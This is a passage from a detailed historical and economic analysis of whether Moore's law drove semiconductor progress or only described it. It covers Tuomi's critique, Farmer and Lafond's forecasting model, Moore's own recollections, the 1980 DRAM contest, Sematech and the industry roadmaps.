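k is whatever the two measurements don't account for, so any error in the total also affects k, and Tuomi showed that the total is doubtful. The last chip on the graph was a 16,384-bit charge-coupled device (CCD). Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components, then calculated as though it had about 64,000. Cleverness contributed a factor of about 50 if 32,000 is right, or about 26 if the chip had only one component per bit.

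If a chip has half or a quarter of its predicted component count, sixteen doublings in sixteen years become fifteen or fourteen, and the doubling time rises only from 12 months to about 13 or 14. Misses of this size don't undermine Moore's broad claim of very fast growth. But because they barely change the trend, his graph is poor evidence that the industry kept closely to any particular schedule.

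Moore's forecast followed from the breakdown. The CCD memory needed no electrical contacts inside its array and was already close to the tightest practical layout, so cleverer design could add little more. Larger chips and finer lines had accounted for 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months, close to the two years he predicted.

Moore was roughly right about the rate of growth but wrong about the number of components per chip, because growth slowed immediately and not towards 1980, as he had expected. If annual doubling had lasted five more years, chips in 1980 would have held 32 times as many components as in 1975. Doubling every two years gives less than six times as many.

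Moore also seems to have underestimated how much cleverness could still add to memory chips. By Flamm's figures, better layout kept adding a factor of about 1.4 with each three-year generation. Over five generations, that is more than a fivefold gain, above Moore's limit of four.

The slowdown of the 1970s is hard to explain if Moore's law was self-fulfilling. Annual doubling had apparently held for ten years, yet firms didn't keep it up when one of its sources ran low. A defender can reply that few firms could have been planning by the law so early, since it had only just been named. If so, belief in the law can explain why the later trend was steady, but not why the first sixteen years were.

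### Tuomi's case against the law

Tuomi went further than Mollick. He argued that Moore's law "never was valid" and that it had not driven the development of microelectronics. Much of his evidence comes from Intel's processors. The first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.4 billion more transistors than that, while doubling every two years would have produced only about 10 million more.

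Between those two chips, the pace of doubling was uneven. In the first decade, the transistor count doubled about every 22 months. After the 80386 family appeared, doubling took about 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it took about 54.

Those figures exaggerate the slowdown, because Tuomi included every processor that Intel listed. Intel sold the Pentium II in 18 variations, and several faster versions of the 486 had as many transistors as the original. Later models with unchanged counts flatten the fitted line. Moore's 1975 version concerned the most complex chips. From Intel's first processor to the Pentium 4, the average doubling time was 24.5 months, almost exactly the two years he predicted. The economist Arnold Kling, summarizing Tuomi's article, put the doubling time at perhaps three years, which is too long for Intel's leading processors over the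 whole period.

The average hides a long lag, though. In 1997 the Pentium II had about 7.5 million transistors, which put it about two and a half years behind a two-year doubling from 1971. By 2000 the Pentium 4 was only about seven months behind. Meanwhile, Intel had moved fast memory from separate chips onto the same piece of silicon as the processor, which took the Celeron from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a couple of months. Those transistors count toward Moore's law like any others, but they are not evidence that Intel hurried its manufacturing to get back on schedule.

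Tuomi's objection to how people date chips is harder to answer. Makers first offered the 16-kilobit DRAM in 1976, but Tuomi would date it to around 1983, based on shipments. Either year is defensible, because Moore's original version was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, and a new chip seldom has the lowest cost. The seven-year gap equals three and a half doublings at the two-year rate, so someone who dates some chips by launch and others by shipments can make almost any data look like regular doubling.

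The choice of chips affects the result just as much. Mollick plotted processor speed, in millions of instructions per second, and found that an exponential curve accounted for 97 percent of the variation. The two points that fitted worst were improved versions of older chips, sold for economy computers. Tuomi plotted the same measure for Intel's processors from 1971 to 1995, including many cheaper and low-power versions, and concluded that speed had not grown exponentially.

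Tuomi makes an arithmetic error about prices that favours his case. By the early 1990s economists had estimated that computer prices, adjusted for quality, were falling by 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi converts this to a halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 or 30 percent a year. Prices falling at those rates halve in about 37 or 23 months. Both are still longer than the popular figure of 18 months, so his conclusion stands.

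The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had based long-range forecasts on exponential trends in computing, published a reply, and Tuomi answered it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, later commented on the dispute in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, which traces some of the confusion to Kurzweil's loose use of "exponential". Strictly, growth is exponential only if its doubling time is constant, and the Intel data are evidence that it wasn't. People also use the word loosely for any enormous increase, such as the rise from 2,250 transistors to 42 million. A self-fulfilling timetable needs a nearly constant doubling time, since firms can't coordinate on an interval that keeps changing.

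Uneven data do not establish Tuomi's other claim, that Moore's law drove nothing, because a firm can aim at a target and miss it. He attributes the fast pace to unusual economic conditions. For decades demand for chips exceeded supply, and the microprocessor shifted much of the cost of designing complex systems from chipmakers to the firms that built computers and wrote software. When the market collapsed in the mid-1980s, Intel had a leading one-megabit memory chip ready for production. Its managers may have believed in the pace of doubling, but they chose not to spend $400 million on factories for the chip and left the DRAM business rather than keep up that pace at a loss.

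### Whether lost time stayed lost

A fitted curve can't show whether the industry made up its delays. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined that question for the costs of many technologies at once. They collected yearly figures for 66 products and processes, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Their general model was

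yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

where y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and v is a chance shock. The number θ describes what happens the year after a shock. If θ is −1, the next change cancels the shock, and the cost returns to a fixed line. If θ is 0, the shock is permanent, as in a random walk with drift. A positive θ means that one disappointing year tends to bring another.

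Most of the series were too short to test individually, so Farmer and Lafond pooled them. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the six years of data up to then and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They compared the errors in the resulting 6,391 forecasts with those expected under each version of the model. The errors grew with time much as a random walk implies. The best match had a θ of 0.63, while a weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25. A θ of zero made the predicted errors too small. The random walk also forecast better on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods.

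Across these technologies, setbacks generally lasted, and another often followed. Five of the 53 series produced a θ of −1, the value for full recovery, but none of the five covered more than eighteen years, and Farmer and Lafond treated them as likely estimation errors. The positive values may also be partly artificial, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes successive changes in a random walk look correlated.

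Transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year over 38 years, halving roughly every 17 months, and θ was 0.19. DRAM costs fell by about 36 percent a year over 37 years, and θ was 0.14. These values of θ imply correlations between one year's change and the next of about +0.18 for transistors and +0.14 for DRAM. If costs fully returned to the trend line within a year, the correlation would be −0.5. With so few years of data, the margin of error is roughly ±0.33, so full recovery within a year is very unlikely, but a slower return remains possible. For example, if costs closed a fifth of the remaining gap each year, the correlation would be −0.1, which is within the margin for both products.

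The same data show how steadily chips improved compared with other technologies. Divided by the yearly trend, a typical yearly shock was worth about 6 months of progress for transistors, 7 for hard disks, 10 for DRAM and 18 for solar panels.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster generally had larger shocks. Transistor costs were steadier than this pattern would suggest, but DRAM costs were not. Transistors may therefore have some extra regularity that a shared timetable could explain. But hard disks were almost as steady, and their performance depends on different physics.

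Farmer and Lafond tested costs, not node dates, and the result for dates could well be different. Flamm reports estimates that DRAM prices fell about 12 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and 64 percent a year over the next three years, but new nodes did not start arriving five times as often. Prices also respond to gluts and shortages, so they can depart from their trend even when makers launch every node on schedule. Checking whether makers kept to schedule requires the announced and actual arrival dates of each node.

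## What archives and interviews show about who planned by the prediction

Chip data show when products appeared, but not why firms chose those dates. To find out whether managers planned by Moore's law, historians have interviewed people from the industry and read company papers. Most of the interviews took place decades after the decisions, often with people whose reputations had grown as the law became better known. Papers from the time were written without hindsight, but managers often wrote them to persuade someone.

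### What Moore said about his own forecasts

Chip executives had no shared expectation in the year before Moore's first paper. Moore recalled a 1964 conference panel at which three of them made forecasts. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year within about ten years. (A logic gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation.) Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, the forecasts implied that the world would need only 3,000 wafers a year, which would cost $30,000 in total to make.

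Moore, then research director of a leading chipmaker, thought Haggerty the most perceptive of the three and Knowles's figure ridiculous, because his own laboratory was struggling to produce a handful of gates. But the industry reached Knowles's figure, and Haggerty's was far too low.

Moore did not expect his forecast to have much influence. He told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that in 1965 he thought he was "just showing a local trend". His argument about cost did not depend on a precise extrapolation, and he told Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*, that he had had no feeling for how precise it was.

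Moore was blunter about the 1975 revision. "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it," he told Mollick in 2005, and he doubted that anyone had paid attention. This remark deserves more weight than most of what he said about his law, because it takes credit away from him.

Intel may have planned by the prediction less than other firms did, since Moore had used Intel's own product plans to make it. He expected Intel's charge-coupled memories to prolong annual doubling, and by his 2006 account the company already had 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit versions on the way. Mollick says Moore's forecasts were accurate partly because he had this kind of inside knowledge, which Moore thought put him a year or two ahead of most people.

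By the mid-1990s Moore was describing the law very differently. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes him as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" that "sort of drives itself", because everyone in the industry knew that a firm that failed to keep up with the curve would fall behind. He repeated the claim to Gibbs the next year. In 2015 he told Courtland that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

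It is hard to tell from these statements when the change came. Moore said he took "20 years or so" to accept having a law named after him. He credited Carver Mead, a researcher at the California Institute of Technology, with naming it in about 1975 or 1976, so the twenty years would end in the mid-1990s. But that is when Moore became comfortable with the name, and firms could have changed their behaviour much earlier or later. In 1996 and 1997 he supported his claim by pointing to the industry's roadmaps, the first of which appeared in 1992. His testimony is therefore mostly about the 1990s and gives little support to the idea that belief in the law kept the pace steady in the two decades before.

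### A forecast that nobody fulfilled

Moore's authority was not enough to make the industry treat a trend as a target. In his 1975 talk, he observed that wafers had grown about as fast as the chips on them and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague later pointed out that this trend implied 57-inch wafers by 2000. In 2006, the most modern factories used 300-millimetre (about 12-inch) wafers.

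The same man made both forecasts in the same talk, but the industry came to treat only the component count as a goal. One likely reason is that firms profited from denser chips regardless of the forecasts. Moore estimated that finished silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre, or about 25 cents per square millimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. A firm that lags pays more for each component and sells slower chips, a combination Moore called "competitively catastrophic".

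That is the ordinary competitive incentive Jones described, and it exists without any forecast. The law could still have mattered if firms used it to estimate how fast their competitors were likely to move. Schaller quotes a 1996 article in which the journalist Michael Malone advised doubling current processing power to learn what competitors would offer in 18 months.

Engineers could plan in detail only a few generations ahead. Moore said he had always been able to see how the industry would produce the next two or three generations of technology, which is six to nine years at three years per generation. Beyond that, he told Courtland, the industry always seemed headed for some kind of wall. The trend line may have made engineers more confident that someone would find a way past the wall, but they could not use it to work out which machine to build.

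Moore also said that staying on the curve took growing effort. He told Gibbs that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, up from $1.9 billion the year before, and that advances his colleagues had once made fairly casually now took teams of PhDs. Intel could afford the increase because its profit margins were holding up. Memory makers were in a slump at the time, but Intel had left that business a decade earlier, so the increase isn't evidence that it was protecting research spending through a slump to meet a target.

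### Carver Mead takes the graph on the road

Mead may have done more than Moore to spread the idea. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) reports that Mead often took Moore's latest plots with him when he visited universities, electronics companies and the military. Mead also showed that smaller transistors worked better, although many people assumed the opposite. He said that Moore's law was about "people's belief in the future" and their willingness to work to bring it about.

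But Mead gave his audiences physics as well as a forecast. He and Bruce Hoeneisen had published a two-part analysis of the fundamental limits of chip technology in 1972, before Moore's law had a name. A company that invested in smaller transistors after a visit from Mead may have been persuaded by his physics. If so, he sped up progress by correcting a mistake about what was possible. This would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because smaller transistors would have worked better whether or not anyone believed him.

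The industry also shared pessimistic beliefs, and at least one of them proved wrong. Mollick reports that chipmakers in the late 1970s expected light-based lithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s. Some therefore spent heavily on replacements, but engineers kept improving the old method, and the industry was still using it when Mollick wrote in 2006.

Not all insiders accept Mead's view. Van Gerven contrasts it with the view of Walden Rhines, former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. Rhines argues that costs fell because manufacturers gained experience, as they do in most industries, and would have fallen even without Moore's graph.

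### A tool for managing Intel and its suppliers

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer gives Moore a much more deliberate role. He used Moore's papers and the speeches of Andrew Grove, who ran Intel for many years, both at Stanford University, and a collection at the Computer History Museum. He also interviewed ten people between 2010 and 2018, including the Intel executives David House and Leslie Vadasz and six Japanese specialists. In addition, he used oral histories that others had recorded with Mead and several of his contemporaries.

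Lécuyer concludes that Moore designed the law as a tool. He used it to push Fairchild and then Intel to develop new products and manufacturing processes, to sell their chips, and to try to outdo other chipmakers. But Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law heavily throughout the industry. Later they established the national and international roadmaps to set the direction and timing of innovation.

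Moore's recollections partly agree with this. He openly described the 1965 article as a sales argument, telling Gibbs that he was "just making the pitch" for complex chips. He also said that nobody planned by the 1975 forecast, which seems to contradict Lécuyer. Both could be right if Intel's managers used the curve to set targets while other firms ignored it. In his interviews, Moore never hints that Intel used the curve this way before the 1990s. The archives are most valuable here because company papers can show such use.

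The effort that Intel's leaders put into promoting the schedule suggests that they didn't expect suppliers to keep it otherwise, since senior managers have little time to spare. Their behaviour makes sense if they faced something like the suppliers' game, in which a toolmaker goes slow because it doubts that the others will be ready. Lécuyer cites a July 1991 *Electronic News* article headlined "Moore: Unify Tech Strategy", which places Moore's public campaign a year before the first national roadmap.

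Intel's leaders may have overestimated their influence, though. Promoting the law also advertised Intel's chips, so they had a reason to do it even if no toolmaker changed its schedule in response. The collections that Lécuyer lists include the papers and speeches of two Intel leaders, which are good evidence of what Intel wanted its suppliers to believe. To find out whether the suppliers responded, a historian would need toolmakers' development schedules from before and after Intel made its case.

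Lécuyer also argues that skilful management of the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. This could be true even if the roadmaps never sped up the arrival of any node. If Intel persuaded suppliers to build tools that suited its own factories, it would have gained an advantage over other chipmakers whatever the pace of new nodes. By Lécuyer's account, Intel's managers had pursued Moore's law relentlessly for decades before its dominance ended, so their commitment was evidently not enough to keep the company ahead.

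### The 64-kilobit memory chip

The best-documented contest from the years before the roadmaps took place around 1980, and Moore believed his graph played a part in it. He told Gibbs that Moore's law was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese chip industry. Once Japanese firms understood that each new DRAM held four times as much as the last, he said, they could "multiply by four as well as any of us" and knew for the first time where the industry was going.

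The published interview gives the sizes of these chips as 1, 4, 16 and 64 megabits, but an editor added the unit in brackets. Kilobits fit the history better, because Japanese firms had already taken three-quarters of the world DRAM market by 1983, before the one-megabit chip came out.

Mollick explains their success without giving the graph any special role. In the 1970s chipmakers used at least 11 families of basic circuit designs, and few firms made compatible products. By about 1980 most important chips used a single approach, MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor). A newcomer could then enter the market by making a standard product well, and DRAM, with its simple, repetitive layout and huge sales, was the obvious choice.

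From 1976 to 1979, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry helped the country's firms prepare by bringing Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi together in a joint research programme. The government contributed about $250 million, or 40 percent of the cost.

Three American companies introduced the 16-kilobit DRAM in 1976. Two more American firms followed in 1977, as did two Japanese firms, which made chips to American designs. By the end of the decade Japanese makers had won a significant share of the market, helped by the higher quality of their chips and by customers at home.

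American firms tried to use new designs and manufacturing methods in their 64-kilobit chips to get a head start on the 256-kilobit generation. Nearly all their projects ran into unexpected problems. Japanese firms upgraded their 16-kilobit designs to 64 kilobits and sold those chips while they continued to work on more advanced 64-kilobit ones. They reached the market almost two years before most of their American competitors. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept pace only by hastily redesigning their chips at enormous cost.

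A delay of almost two years did great damage in this market. A new generation was due about every three years, so a late firm had little more than a year to sell its chip before the next one appeared. Mollick points out that the cost of making a DRAM fell rapidly as production grew. The first firms to sell one could therefore keep cutting prices, and a late firm had to match them while its own costs were still high. Moore told Gibbs that a chip factory costs so much to build and staff that in a slump its owner will keep it running and sell chips for less than their full cost. DRAM prices had just fallen by 80 percent in a year.

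Mollick concludes that competition now prevented firms from innovating either more slowly or faster than the Moore's law curve. The claim about innovating faster needs qualifying, because the American firms suffered for attempting too large a technical step, not for arriving early. Most of them arrived late, and a firm that had succeeded with the same ambitious design might have done very well. A cautious manager would still have learned to attempt no more than the next step, much as MacKenzie's supercomputer designers did. This could explain why chipmakers seldom got far ahead of the trend. They had reason to be cautious even without a forecast, because they knew that a competitor could start selling a simpler chip while they were still perfecting a better one.

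Mollick thinks the American firms' delays would have postponed the whole generation in earlier years, when only a few companies could make a particular chip in large numbers. Around 1980, however, Japanese firms had chosen a different technical approach and avoided the same problems. The 64-kilobit generation therefore arrived at the expected time, despite the failure of most of the firms that had led the previous one.

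On this account, competition, helped by Japanese public money, kept the trend on schedule. Belief in the trend may have had an influence at one point, when Japanese firms chose their target. If Moore was right, they extended the series to decide the size of the next chip, and perhaps its date. Mollick cites no planning document that shows this, and firms could have learned the same thing from competitors' announcements or customers' requests. Most American firms were late, even though they could also have extended the series by multiplying by four.

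### Customers and the next chip

Chipmakers may also have kept pace because their customers expected it. Schaller writes that Moore's law led users to expect a continuous stream of faster, better and cheaper products. This is plausible, but sales figures alone can't confirm it, because customers may buy a new chip for being better or cheaper without ever thinking about the trend.

Much of the evidence on memory chips likewise shows ordinary market behavior, in which buyers take more of a product as it gets cheaper and need no forecast to do so. Mollick writes that a large proportion of buyers upgraded with each DRAM generation and that makers typically could not meet demand. Moore told Gibbs that the market had always rescued the industry from its slumps, because personal computers kept using more memory as prices fell.

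Intel's customers judged processors by performance rather than by the number of components, as the 486 illustrates. Mollick reports that the first model, released in 1989, ran 20 million instructions per second. Intel followed it with a model that ran 27 million in 1990 and one that ran 41 million in 1991. All three had the same number of transistors, but a buyer who expected performance to double in two years would have been satisfied. Such expectations pressed Intel to improve its products regularly, but for a while it could meet them with better designs and no new node.

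Software is often said to have reinforced the cycle. If a company writes programs for the computers it expects people to own in two years, those programs will run slowly on today's machines, giving owners a reason to buy the next processor. Mollick lists the alliance between Microsoft and Intel among the forces that reinforced the trend after the mid-1980s, but he does not examine how it worked. Product plans written before the chips they relied on existed would be much better evidence. The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer demonstrably planned this way, but he was building a few very expensive machines, and makers of personal computers may have planned quite differently.

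Moore thought customers' habits could also slow the industry. He told Courtland that people would replace their products fairly quickly as long as each new one did something more. If they began keeping equipment for three to five years instead of replacing it every year, the industry would slow down "quite a bit". In this account, customers influence the pace through their spending, as the growing-demand explanation holds, and belief in Moore's law is at most one reason they spend.

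### How much of the history rests on memory

Much of the evidence about the early years comes from people looking back.

| Period | Evidence | When and where it was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Moore thought he was showing a local trend | 2015, by Courtland |
| 1975 | Moore thought no firm was planning by his forecast | 2005, by Mollick |
| The law's early years | Mead showed Moore's plots to companies and the military | 2023, by van Gerven |
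| About 1980 | Japanese firms aimed for the next fourfold step | 1997, by Gibbs |
| Mid-1980s | Analysts equated the industry's pace with Moore's law | 1984, in a study that Mollick cites |
| 1991 | Moore called for a unified technology strategy | 1991, in *Electronic News* |
| 1996 | Moore said the law "sort of drives itself" | 1996, by Schaller |

Retellings differ even on simple facts. Schaller writes that Moore based his 1965 forecast on three data points, van Gerven writes four, and the Computer History Museum counts five. Schaller also reports that Moore changed the doubling time to 18 months in 1975, but Moore told Gibbs that he "never said 18 months".

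Several articles also rely on the same witness, Moore himself. When van Gerven writes that Moore agreed with Mead about the power of belief, he quotes the same sentence about a self-fulfilling prophecy that Schaller had quoted 27 years earlier. Moore also had a stake in the law's reputation, since he had co-founded the company that gained most from its prestige.

Historians can use Lécuyer's archives to check these memories against what people wrote at the time. The archives strengthen the case that some managers deliberately planned by the law, but they can't establish how fast chips would have improved if those managers had expected something else. The 64-kilobit contest comes closer to answering that question, because one group of firms fell behind while another kept the generation on time. In that contest, the evidence that competition drove progress is much stronger than the evidence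 that belief in the law did.

The contest over DRAM also limits how far back Lécuyer's explanation applies. Intel was not one of the two American firms that kept pace with the 64-kilobit chip, and by the middle of the decade it had stopped making DRAM. The industry measured its progress by DRAM in those years, and Japanese firms were setting the pace. Whatever Intel's managers believed about Moore's law, they could not impose a timetable on the rest of the industry until later.

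## How the industry roadmaps were written and used

American chipmakers began writing a joint timetable only after Congress made it safer for competitors to plan research together. Before that, Moore recalled, fear of antitrust law had kept them from discussing their work with each other except at certain conferences. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave partial protection to research ventures that registered with the government. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who advised on such ventures, explained this protection at a 2001 symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Courts would judge joint research by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition, and firms that lost a case would not have to pay three times the loss they had caused. Flamm told the same meeting that he knew of no earlier competitive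 industry that had collaborated on investment in technology without forming a cartel.

### Sematech

In 1987, 14 American companies founded Sematech, a research consortium to improve their chip manufacturing. Moore explained in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that they did so because Japanese factories got 98 percent of their wafers through the production line, while American ones managed 80 to 90 percent. Together the companies paid $100 million a year, which the federal government matched. Public funding totaled about $850 million by the time it ended in 1997.

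Sematech started badly. It planned two production lines, but some members expected it to give them the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. It became more useful when it began working with equipment makers, many of which made only one kind of machine. Sematech helped them make their tools more reliable and told them what chipmakers would need next.

Moore also valued the conversations between companies. Once they could talk, they found that they were heading in much the same direction and working on much the same problems. If they learned this in the consortium's early years, which Moore knew best, their research was already aligned before any national roadmap existed. A shared belief in Moore's law could have caused this, but so could competition or the fact that smaller transistors worked better.

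Sematech's future members had already tried some joint planning. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes about 30 workshops they held in 1987 and 1988. The lithography group wanted to print features 0.35 micrometres (350 nanometres) wide by 1993, and considered X-rays as one option. It did not foresee that chipmakers would reach that width by extending a type of ultraviolet lithography they already used, which the industry decided to do only in 1994.

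### From a plan to speed up to a plan to keep pace

The first national plan was more ambitious than Moore's law. In April 1991 a committee that Congress had set up to devise a semiconductor strategy brought together nearly 100 people from chipmakers, equipment makers, universities and government for a workshop in North Carolina called Microtech 2000. They had to decide whether American firms could develop a 0.12-micrometre process earlier than forecasts at the time predicted, and they concluded that the industry could be about one generation ahead by 2000. Spencer and Seidel report that readers in the industry generally believed this was possible but questioned whether it would pay.

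The committee was due to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, to continue the work. Moore chaired the association's technology committee, and in 1992 a group he led set out to update the Microtech report. The group replaced the report's schedule with a slower one.

| Smallest feature (micrometres) | Microtech 2000 (1991) | 1992 roadmap | 1994 roadmap |
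|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 0.12 (0.13 in the 1994 roadmap) | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 |
| 0.10 | | 2007 | 2007 |
| 0.07 | | | 2010 |

Part of the difference may be that the groups dated different milestones. The Microtech workshop planned for engineering samples and early production, while the 1992 roadmap gave dates for the start of production. But the intervals also changed. Two of the three steps in the Microtech schedule take two years, while every step in the later roadmaps takes three, the historical interval between nodes.

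About 200 people wrote the 1992 roadmap at a three-day workshop near Dallas that November. The trade association sponsored it, and Sematech organized it with the Semiconductor Research Corporation, through which chipmakers paid for university research. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who later represented the United States on the international roadmap committee, called this first edition "pretty rushed" compared with its successors. Nearly 300 people attended the one-day meeting for the 1994 edition, where the working groups presented drafts they had already agreed on. A third national edition followed in 1997.

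In April 1998 the Semiconductor Industry Association invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to take part in its roadmap. An interim international update appeared that year, followed by a full international edition in 1999. Industry associations from these four regions and the United States jointly sponsored the association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003). Paolo Gargini, the Intel executive who chaired the international committee, told the trade magazine Solid State Technology that comments on the American editions had shown that needs differed between countries. Foreign firms could already read those editions because the association distributed them free worldwide.

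Doering said the international roadmap had about 200 American participants. Almost half worked for chipmakers. About 30 percent worked for suppliers, who therefore helped write the timetable they would have to meet. The rest came from consortia, universities and government.

### Needs first, solutions later

In *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, Garcia (1997) reconstructed the 1992 process from interviews with four Sematech employees who had worked on it. A steering committee of 20 senior people from industry and government began work about six months before the workshop. One consultant drew up a table of what chips should be like at each date, and another, who had run semiconductor planning at IBM, set the cost targets. Eleven working groups, each covering a field such as lithography or packaging, then drafted roadmaps to fit the table and the cost targets.

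Garcia's interviewees defended this top-down order. They said that if each group had started from what its own field could do, the eleven plans would not have matched and would have been full of gaps.

Participants at the workshop were supposed to discuss what the industry needed, not promote particular solutions. Each room had a crystal bowl, and anyone who broke the rule had to put money in it. The organizers chose every participant and allowed no substitutes. They also told the groups not to propose new organizations or count on much more money from industry. Each group had to list needs that nobody was working on and "show-stoppers", meaning problems that would defeat the plan if nobody dealt with them.

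By 2001, eight international groups worked on particular technologies and four worked on subjects that affected all of them, such as measurement. The groups rewrote the roadmap every second year and updated its tables in the years between. Each full edition covered the next 15 years.

Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* reproduces a table from the 2001 edition of the roadmap, with values for each year through 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. White entries meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were improving it. Yellow entries meant that a solution suitable for manufacturing was known, and red entries meant that no such solution was known. People in the industry called a column of red entries the "red brick wall".

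The DRAM entries show how these values were calculated. Half-pitch, the main measure of feature size, is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeated pattern. Dividing the area of one memory cell by the square of the half-pitch removes the effect of finer printing and shows how tight the layout had to be.

| Year | Half-pitch (nanometres) | Cell area (square micrometres) | Cell area ÷ half-pitch squared |
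|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 0.135 | 8 |
| 2003 | 100 | 0.060 | 6 |
| 2007 | 65 | 0.025 | 6 |
| 2010 | 45 | 0.0122 | 6 |
| 2013 | 32 | 0.0041 | 4 |
| 2016 | 22 | 0.0019 | 4 |

The first yellow entry for cell area was in 2003, when the layout had to shrink from eight squares to six, and the first red one was in 2013, when it had to shrink from six to four. The roadmap assumed that printing would improve smoothly and that designers would find a better layout in each of those two years, then used the colors to mark how much anyone knew about how to do it.

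### From a memory target to a lithography machine

The 1992 roadmap called for DRAM chips to grow from 16 megabits in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007. That is a 1,024-fold increase, or a factor of four in each of five three-year generations. The smallest features were to shrink from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres, which would fit 25 times as many components into the same area. The chip itself was to grow from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres, or 7.6-fold. Better layout had to supply the rest:

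1,024 ≈ 25 × 7.6 × 5.4

A layout contribution of 5.4 times over five generations is 1.4 times per generation, the same as Flamm gives for earlier DRAM chips. The roadmap called for the industry to repeat its past growth, with each source contributing the same share as before.

To meet the memory target, lithography had to print lines one-fifth as wide within fifteen years. The working group also had to stay within a budget. Under the roadmap, the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer was to fall from $4.00 to $3.50, with 35 percent allotted to lithography. If that share stayed the same, lithography could cost $1.40 per square centimetre at the beginning and about $1.23 at the end.

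No single company could meet such a target. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. The lithography chapter of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) has separate charts of possible solutions for exposure machines, resists, masks and measurement, each relevant to a different group of suppliers.

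The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) tied finer printing to ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 193 and 157 nanometres. Machine builders such as ASM Lithography would need lenses made of new materials, including calcium fluoride, and chemical companies would have to develop resists for those wavelengths. The lithography group reported that poor performance and short supply of both materials had already slowed progress. It also doubted that measurement techniques would be good enough to control line width and overlay, which is how accurately each printed layer lines up with the others.

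As in the suppliers' game, a company developing a resist for 157-nanometre light would earn little from it if nobody could make the calcium fluoride lenses. The roadmap showed the resist maker when the industry expected to need its product and whether the lenses were likely to be late, though it could not solve the problem of making them.

The tables still left suppliers with many details to work out. Syed Rizvi of the mask maker Photronics complained in *NTRS critical-level lithography* (1998) that the 1997 requirements for line width and overlay needed more detail and clearer definitions. He thought this was urgent because the industry was about to compare possible successors to optical lithography for production in 2001.

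### Whether the targets came from the law

The 1994 edition of the roadmap assumed that Moore's law, taken to mean a fourfold increase in complexity every three years, would continue for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but according to Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the coordinating committee built the roadmap around the old rate.

Moore's law was therefore the schedule people fell back on when they could not agree on another. In 1991 and 1992 they chose it over a faster schedule that engineers considered possible but the industry doubted was worth the money. In 1994 they chose it over a slower one because the doubters had not agreed on a replacement figure. Several hundred people from competing firms could settle on a historical rate more easily than negotiate a new one. The prediction affected the industry's plans, whether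 or not it changed when chips arrived.

In the 2001 table, the half-pitch falls to about 0.7 of its previous value every three years, from 130 nanometres to 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22. This also suggests that the figures were not simply suppliers' estimates of what they could deliver, which would hardly have been so even over 15 years.

Suppliers had more influence when the authors revised a target. The 2001 edition of the roadmap required a DRAM cell of 0.038 square micrometres for 2005. The 2005 edition raised this to 0.0514, about 35 percent larger. Yet all four full editions from 2001 to 2007 required 0.0122 for 2010. The authors still expected engineers to catch up with the original schedule by 2010, which meant shrinking the cell by 25 percent a year instead of the 20 percent implied by the 2001 figures.

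In 2003 the roadmap relaxed its 2013 target from 0.0041 to 0.0061 square micrometres, which again allowed six squares per cell. The earlier figure had depended on a layout that nobody knew how to make. The roadmap took its general pace from the historical trend but relaxed targets when engineers had no solution in sight.

### What a published date added

Before 1992 a supplier could project the trend on its own, as Moore believed Japanese memory makers had done. The roadmap gave every supplier the same date and let each see which other parts of the process might not be ready. It was also more than a forecast. Flamm told the 2001 symposium that people used it to identify show-stoppers and then "mobilize people to address those 'choke points'".

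There is good evidence that the roadmaps redirected research. The 1992 groups concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing, packaging and simulation compared with manufacturing. Partly for that reason, Sematech's board ordered new programmes in those fields in 1993. By the time Spencer and Seidel wrote, Sematech had adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan and organized its work by the same fields, and the federal government was using it to help decide which semiconductor research to fund.

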